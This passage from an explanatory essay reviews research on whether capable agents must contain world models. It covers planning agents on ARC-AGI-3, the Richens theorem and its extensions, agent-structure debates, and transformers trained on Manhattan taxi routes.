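*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act directly. A plan alternates proposed actions with the states the agent expects them to produce. Reinforcement learning made the plans 22.8% longer on average, while the frequency of planning rose by only 2.0 percentage points. The version with 30 billion parameters was competitive with far larger systems and used 26% to 95% fewer reasoning tokens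 than competitive agents of its size.

Both studies show that agents can learn to write useful-looking forecasts and perform well, but not that the forecasts determine their actions. Deng and colleagues trained one version of their agent on example plans that another language model had reconstructed from recorded reasoning, so those plans were not necessarily what had produced the actions. A model's account of its own reasoning can also be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but inside the network one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Researchers could test more directly whether a written forecast affects an agent's actions by editing one predicted state and seeing whether the next action changes to match.

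### Working out the rules of a game

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. All four could write and run code, and each had additional requirements:

1. The first agent had to keep notes describing how the game works.
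2. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game.
3. The third also received regular prompts to simplify its program.
4. The fourth also had to make its program reproduce every recorded screen exactly, with tools for checking this.

The 25 public games have 183 levels. The table shows the share of these levels that each agent completed in one attempt at each game. The agents used slightly updated software with GPT-5.6 Sol.

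| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 54% | 50% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 61% | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 80% | 71% | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 91% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 97% | not tested | not tested | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 100% | not tested | not tested | 100% |

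Requiring a program did not help by itself, and it clearly worsened results with GPT-5.5 at high effort. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator took effort away from solving the game. The agent with a checked program did best in the four main comparisons, but it used about two to three times as many resources as the agent with notes. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with notes completed every level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, and the agent with a checked program used 55% fewer.

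A program that reproduces every past screen can still be wrong about what comes next. Rodionov also noticed a kind of tunnel vision, in which an agent keeps missing a simple clue. In a run he later discarded because a computer restarted, an agent with a checked program used 1,008 actions on the first level of a game, compared with a human baseline of 61.

### Need and benefit

Rodionov concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort does not need an executable world model to complete these games. But the agent with notes still had a world model, in the form of a file that described the rules in words, which it consulted and revised as it played. This is an explicit model in the sense used for the five rooms. The agent could also write short programs for calculations. The experiment therefore shows that the model need not be a permanent program, but it does not show that planning needs no model.

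The other comparisons have a similar limit, because taking away the simulator doesn't take away what the language model already knows about the effects of actions. An agent in ALFWorld that opens a fridge to look for an apple may be using that knowledge to look ahead, or it may just have learned that opening fridges tends to come next in such texts. Its success rate is the same either way. These tests measure how much a simulator adds to what the agent already has, and the results range from a clear gain to a clear loss.

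To test whether planning requires an internal model, researchers would have to remove an agent's knowledge of what its actions lead to while leaving its other abilities intact. Taufeeque and colleagues could alter the Sokoban network's rule about walls, but nobody did anything comparable in these agent studies.

Unfamiliar games offer indirect evidence, because an agent can't have stored answers for rules it has never seen. Rodionov cites an analysis of 160 records of earlier models playing ARC-AGI-3. Some agents noticed what an action did in one place but never inferred a correct general rule. Others completed an early level without learning anything that carried over to later ones, which suggests an agent can get through some levels without a usable model of the game. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect scores are harder to interpret, because the games were public before its release and it may have seen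 some of them in training.

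## Agents that can pursue many goals

The experiments on language models could not settle whether an agent needs to know what its actions lead to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain an approximately correct transition function, however its designers built or trained it. They presented this as an answer to Brooks, who had argued that intelligent behaviour needs no representation of the world.

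### Goals with several steps

The theorem covers environments like the five-room building. These environments have finitely many states, at least two available actions, and transition probabilities that never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and never chooses at random.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. "Reach C eventually, then be in E at the next step" has two sub-goals, so its *depth* is 2. A goal can also consist of several alternative sequences. The agent then succeeds if it completes any one of them, and the goal's depth is that of the longest.

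The agent's *failure rate* $\delta$ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this limit for every goal up to some depth $n$.

Let $p$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and $\hat p$ the estimate that an outsider can extract from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues proved that

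$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that can handle goals of depth 51, the error is at most 0.1 when $\delta$ is 0 and at most about 0.14 when $\delta$ is 0.5. Greater depth can make up for less skill, so an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best one ($\delta = 0.9$) must still encode this probability to within 0.1 if it can handle goals of depth 501.

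### Reading a model from first moves

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose the door between B and D jams one time in ten. An outsider who doesn't know this can find out by questioning a machine in room A:

1. Offer the machine a goal with two alternatives. It can move to B first and then try the door from B to D ten times, getting through *at most* $k$ times. Or it can move to C first and then try the same door ten times, getting through *more than* $k$ times.
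2. Look only at its first move. Going to B is a bet on "at most $k$", and going to C is a bet on "more than $k$".
3. Start with $k = 0$ and raise it until the machine switches from C to B.
4. Divide that value of $k$ by the number of tries.
5. Repeat the procedure for every other combination of state, action and next state.

The table gives the chance of success for each alternative around the point where the machine switches.

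| $k$ | At most $k$ | More than $k$ | Best first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7% | 93% | C |
| 8 | 26% | 74% | C |
| 9 | 65% | 35% | B |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | B |

A perfect agent switches at 9, which gives the correct estimate of 0.9. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose either option as long as it is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. It could go to C when $k$ is 9, since 35% is more than half of 65%, and the estimate would then be 1. But it can't go to B when $k$ is 8, because 26% is less than half of 74%. The estimate is therefore still close to 0.9, even though the agent can choose the worse option.

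Each try uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and one for the result, and the first move uses one more. Ten tries therefore need a depth of 21, and a depth of 51 allows 25 tries. With 25 tries, the procedure would miss a door that jams 1% of the time. The machine would have a 78% chance of getting through all 25 times, so a perfect agent would make the same choices as if the door never jammed. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or limited horizons don't need to learn about rare transitions.

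The extracted model is more than an as-if model. The observer who attributed beliefs to a doorstop had to know the environment already. Here, the outsider knows nothing about the door at first and learns from the machine's choices how often the door jams, so that information must have been in the machine.

### A test, and an exception

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents took 500 to 10,000 random steps, learned from the results and then chose actions for new goals. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Much deeper goals reduced the error only to 0.031, presumably because most of what remained came from what the agents had learned.

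Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The extraction still worked, because the agents did well on average. But these agents had an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows only that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices. It does not show that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

A second theorem covers agents that care only about the next step. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers and wants a red light to come on immediately. It only needs to know which lever is more likely to turn on the light. The same choice would be best whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, and it would be just as good as the alternative if the levers were equally likely to work. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices can't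 be used to bound any individual transition probability. This fits the earlier cases of regulators that do well without modelling what their actions lead to.

The machine's twenty answers revealed where the doors were in the five-room building, even though each goal was just to reach one room, because the machine always took the shortest route. The goals in the theorem have no deadline, so even a machine that wanders at random will eventually reach any room. Such a machine's answers reveal nothing about the doors until its goals require it to weigh one uncertain outcome against another.

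### Agents that toss coins or can't see where they are

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" always does at least half as well as the best agent, so it can achieve a failure rate of 0.5 without knowing anything. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the two differ enough in probability. The guarantee is weaker than in the original theorem. For a probability of 0.5 and 25 tries, the error can be up to about 0.18 for a perfect agent and 0.28 for one with a failure rate of 0.4.

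Cifuentes also showed that the procedure works with much simpler goals, each needing only two sequences rather than every possible pattern of successes and failures. For the jamming door, one could ask the machine to choose between finding it jammed on the next try and getting through it several times in a row. A perfect agent prefers 21 successes in a row to a single jam, since $0.9^{21}$ is about 0.11, but prefers the jam to 22 successes. Those two choices put the probability of a jam between about 0.099 and 0.103.

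His result for partly hidden environments holds even if all five rooms look identical, so that the machine can't tell which room it is in and might complete a goal without detecting it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true rooms and have no time limit, so after its first move the machine can move at random and will eventually make the required tries. It needs only the odds for the door and enough arithmetic to place the right bet. The result would fail if the goals referred to what the machine observes, because a perfect agent in identical rooms wouldn't need any of the odds. It might also fail if there were a penalty for taking too long.

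A machine like this contains a correct transition function but couldn't use it to reach the food, because it can't tell which room it is in. An agent can therefore have a model of what actions do without being able to apply that model to its own situation.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, treated hidden states more realistically. His agents bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two knocks on a wall mean that a door will probably open, and one knock means that it probably won't. An agent whose memory was the same in both cases would have to place the same bet, and would often lose. Nayebi proved that an agent that does well on average must remember such differences if its tasks test them. It need not remember differences that none of its goals depend on. The result resembles Wentworth's for regulators with a memory, but it doesn't require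 perfect choices or a memory that stores as little as possible.

Nayebi also proved that the extracted model doesn't in general answer counterfactual questions, meaning questions about what would have happened *on the same occasion* if the agent had acted differently. An agent can plan without answering them. It is enough to know what would probably follow from each action, including actions that the agent never takes, and the extracted model contains that information. Suppose each of two buttons lights a lamp half of the time. In one world, a hidden coin toss makes both buttons work or neither. In another, it makes exactly one work. The transition function is the same in both worlds, since each button always has a 0.5 probability of lighting the lamp. But if someone presses the left button and the lamp stays dark, the right one would have failed too in the first world and worked in the second.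 An agent choosing a button beforehand doesn't need to know which world it is in.

### Changes in the world

In the five-room building, moving the meal changed the goal, while shutting a door changed the world. The 2025 theorem covers only new goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, covers changes in the world.

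Suppose an agent sees whether the street is wet, then bets on whether it has rained. To bet well, it needs to know only that rain and wet streets tend to occur together. If it is then told that a cleaner has hosed the street, it can keep betting well only if it stops treating the wet street as evidence of rain. If someone made it rain instead, the agent should expect a wet street. An agent that adapts correctly to enough such changes must have learned that rain wets streets and not the reverse.

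Richens and Everitt proved that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model, including which variables affect which, from the choices of an agent that adapts perfectly to all such changes. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. They again find the point at which the agent switches, this time by mixing several changes in varying proportions and noting which mixtures alter the best decision.

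The proof applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the world, as with a prediction or a diagnosis. It doesn't cover a machine walking through rooms, because every move changes what is possible next. Richens and colleagues compared the two results and concluded that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, a perfect planner can know how today's weather and street conditions lead to tomorrow's without knowing whether today's rain caused today's wet street.

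### A table that satisfies the theorem

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a model is *encoded* in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. For example, a lookup table could list the best action for every goal up to depth 51, in every room and for every record of progress so far. The table would be impossibly large for most environments, but the theorem sets no limit on size. Because its failure rate is zero, an outsider could extract every transition probability from it to within 0.1. Yet the table, like Schoppers's universal plans, never compares anything.

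If someone shuts the door between B and D, the outsider still extracts a model in which the door is open. The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities never change, so it doesn't distinguish the table from a system that could correct its model.

The theorem therefore shows that an internal model is mathematically necessary, in the sense used for the five rooms, for *general competence*. It applies to any system that succeeds at enough goals, whether or not the system plans. It doesn't cover simple planners, such as a machine that can only look ahead to find food in D. That machine plainly has a list of doors, but it isn't general enough for the theorem to apply.

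### Must an agent have separate parts?

If the table could be ruled out, competent behaviour might be good evidence of planning. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) asked for a proof of a similar claim, that a system which reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes very likely contains a world model and a search process. He wanted these to be separate parts with narrow connections between them. The search process would take in a problem and return a plan, and the world model would take in observations and answer queries from the search process.

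Wentworth had already ruled out results like the 2025 theorem. He gave no credit for showing that a system behaves as if it had a model, and he excluded environments in which nothing is hidden. Cifuentes and Nayebi deal with hidden states, but their results still concern the information the agent must hold, not how its parts are arranged.

Alex Altair tried to state the question precisely in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). Altair identifies lookup tables as the obvious counterexample and suggests two ways to exclude them. One is to limit the length of a system's description, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations and a planner can be much shorter. The other is to keep adding new environments until they produce observations that the table has no row for. The environments also have to vary enough, because if they were all mazes without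 loops, a system could solve every one by following the left-hand wall, with no model or planning. Altair describes the idea as not yet a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "agent structure", still lack definitions.

Limiting the length might exclude tables, but it would not necessarily produce separate parts. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint described an agent that improves its plan without ever storing a single model:

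1. Start with any plan.
2. Draw several possible models of the world at random.
3. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
4. Adjust the plan slightly in the direction that each model favours, giving more weight to models with better scores.
5. Discard the models and repeat.

In one case, the door between B and D is locked on 45% of days. On a map with the door open, B is better than C by 0.09, and on a map with it locked, C is better by about 0.15. Weighting these by 0.55 and 0.45 gives a push of 0.05 towards B and 0.07 towards C. Over many rounds, the plan drifts to C, which a machine with one complete model would also choose. But the agent's memory never holds a map that represents its overall view of the building.

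Flint is right that someone reading this program's code could find it hard to separate the modelling from the planning, but the program does use models. In each round, it works out what would follow from going to B or C on some map, and the result determines how the plan changes. The agent also has to keep its evidence and a way of scoring maps against it. So Flint's argument counts against the idea that a planner must store one model in one place, but not against the idea that it must represent absent states. It doesn't refute Wentworth's proposal either, since Wentworth asked only whether separate parts are *very likely*.

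Flint accepted that his agent would generally need more computation than one with separate parts, and thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents must separate modelling from planning. He gave an example that suggests this, in which a computer sends out simple robots each day and makes more of those that collected the most resources. It is hard to locate a world model in this process, if it has one. To speed it up, engineers could train a predictor of how well a robot design will do and search for designs that score well. The faster version clearly contains both a model and a search. If efficiency does require this separation, agents would need a separate model in practice, though not as a matter of mathematics.

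### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests how much of a map networks learn when they are trained for only one kind of goal, giving directions between points in Manhattan. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The networks never saw the map itself, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The start and end points came from real taxi rides, and the researchers generated the routes between them as shortest paths, shortest paths with the street lengths varied, or random walks.

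The networks did very well on the usual measures. Their next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But legal turns are weak evidence that a network has an internal map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

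They therefore tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, as equivalent. The network trained on random walks did so about half the time, and the others did so 10% of the time or less. When the researchers tried to reconstruct a map from the routes the networks produced, they got streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

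| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, varied lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

These results are consistent with the theorem. The networks pursue only one kind of goal, reaching a destination, and they can't be asked to bet on how often a turn will succeed. The detours also show that two of the networks were competent only on expected routes. In this respect, the networks trained on shortest paths resemble the five-room machine with four answers more than the one with twenty.

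In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later examined the internals of these networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's current position from the network's activations at least nine times out of ten. A probe could also predict which intersection a legal turn would lead to in 89% of cases. To test whether the network used this information, they changed its activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

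Beckmann and colleagues found that the system made mistakes because it sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. On long journeys, when the destination was still far away, the pattern for the true position weakened and the pattern for another intersection could replace it. The system had rarely encountered this situation in training. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so confusing them was usually harmless, but it sometimes led to a turn where there was no street. When the researchers continually strengthened the pattern for the correct position, the share of routes completed despite adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%.

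Vafa and colleagues' conclusion is better supported for the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections from them. The network that gave the shortest directions therefore had a poor map, unlike the one trained on random routes, which had a good one. Random routes include places and turns that an efficient driver would never try, and a useful model has to cover those too.

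The case also shows the limits of inferring an agent's internal model from its behaviour. The map reconstructed from the network's routes was incoherent, although the network's internal map was largely correct. Richens and colleagues had warned that their procedure could underestimate what an agent knows if, for example, the agent plans badly.

Having a good map is not enough to make this network a planner. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network's representation of its position favours turns that are legal there, and a separate "goal compass" favours turns towards the destination. When they removed the compass, the turns stayed legal but the network rarely reached distant destinations. Neither mechanism needs to compare routes. A driver who had a compass and knew the nearest corner well could choose turns the same way, and would be just as likely to head into a dead end that lay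 in the right direction. There is also no way to tell the network that a street has closed, because its input can contain only a start, a destination and the turns so far.
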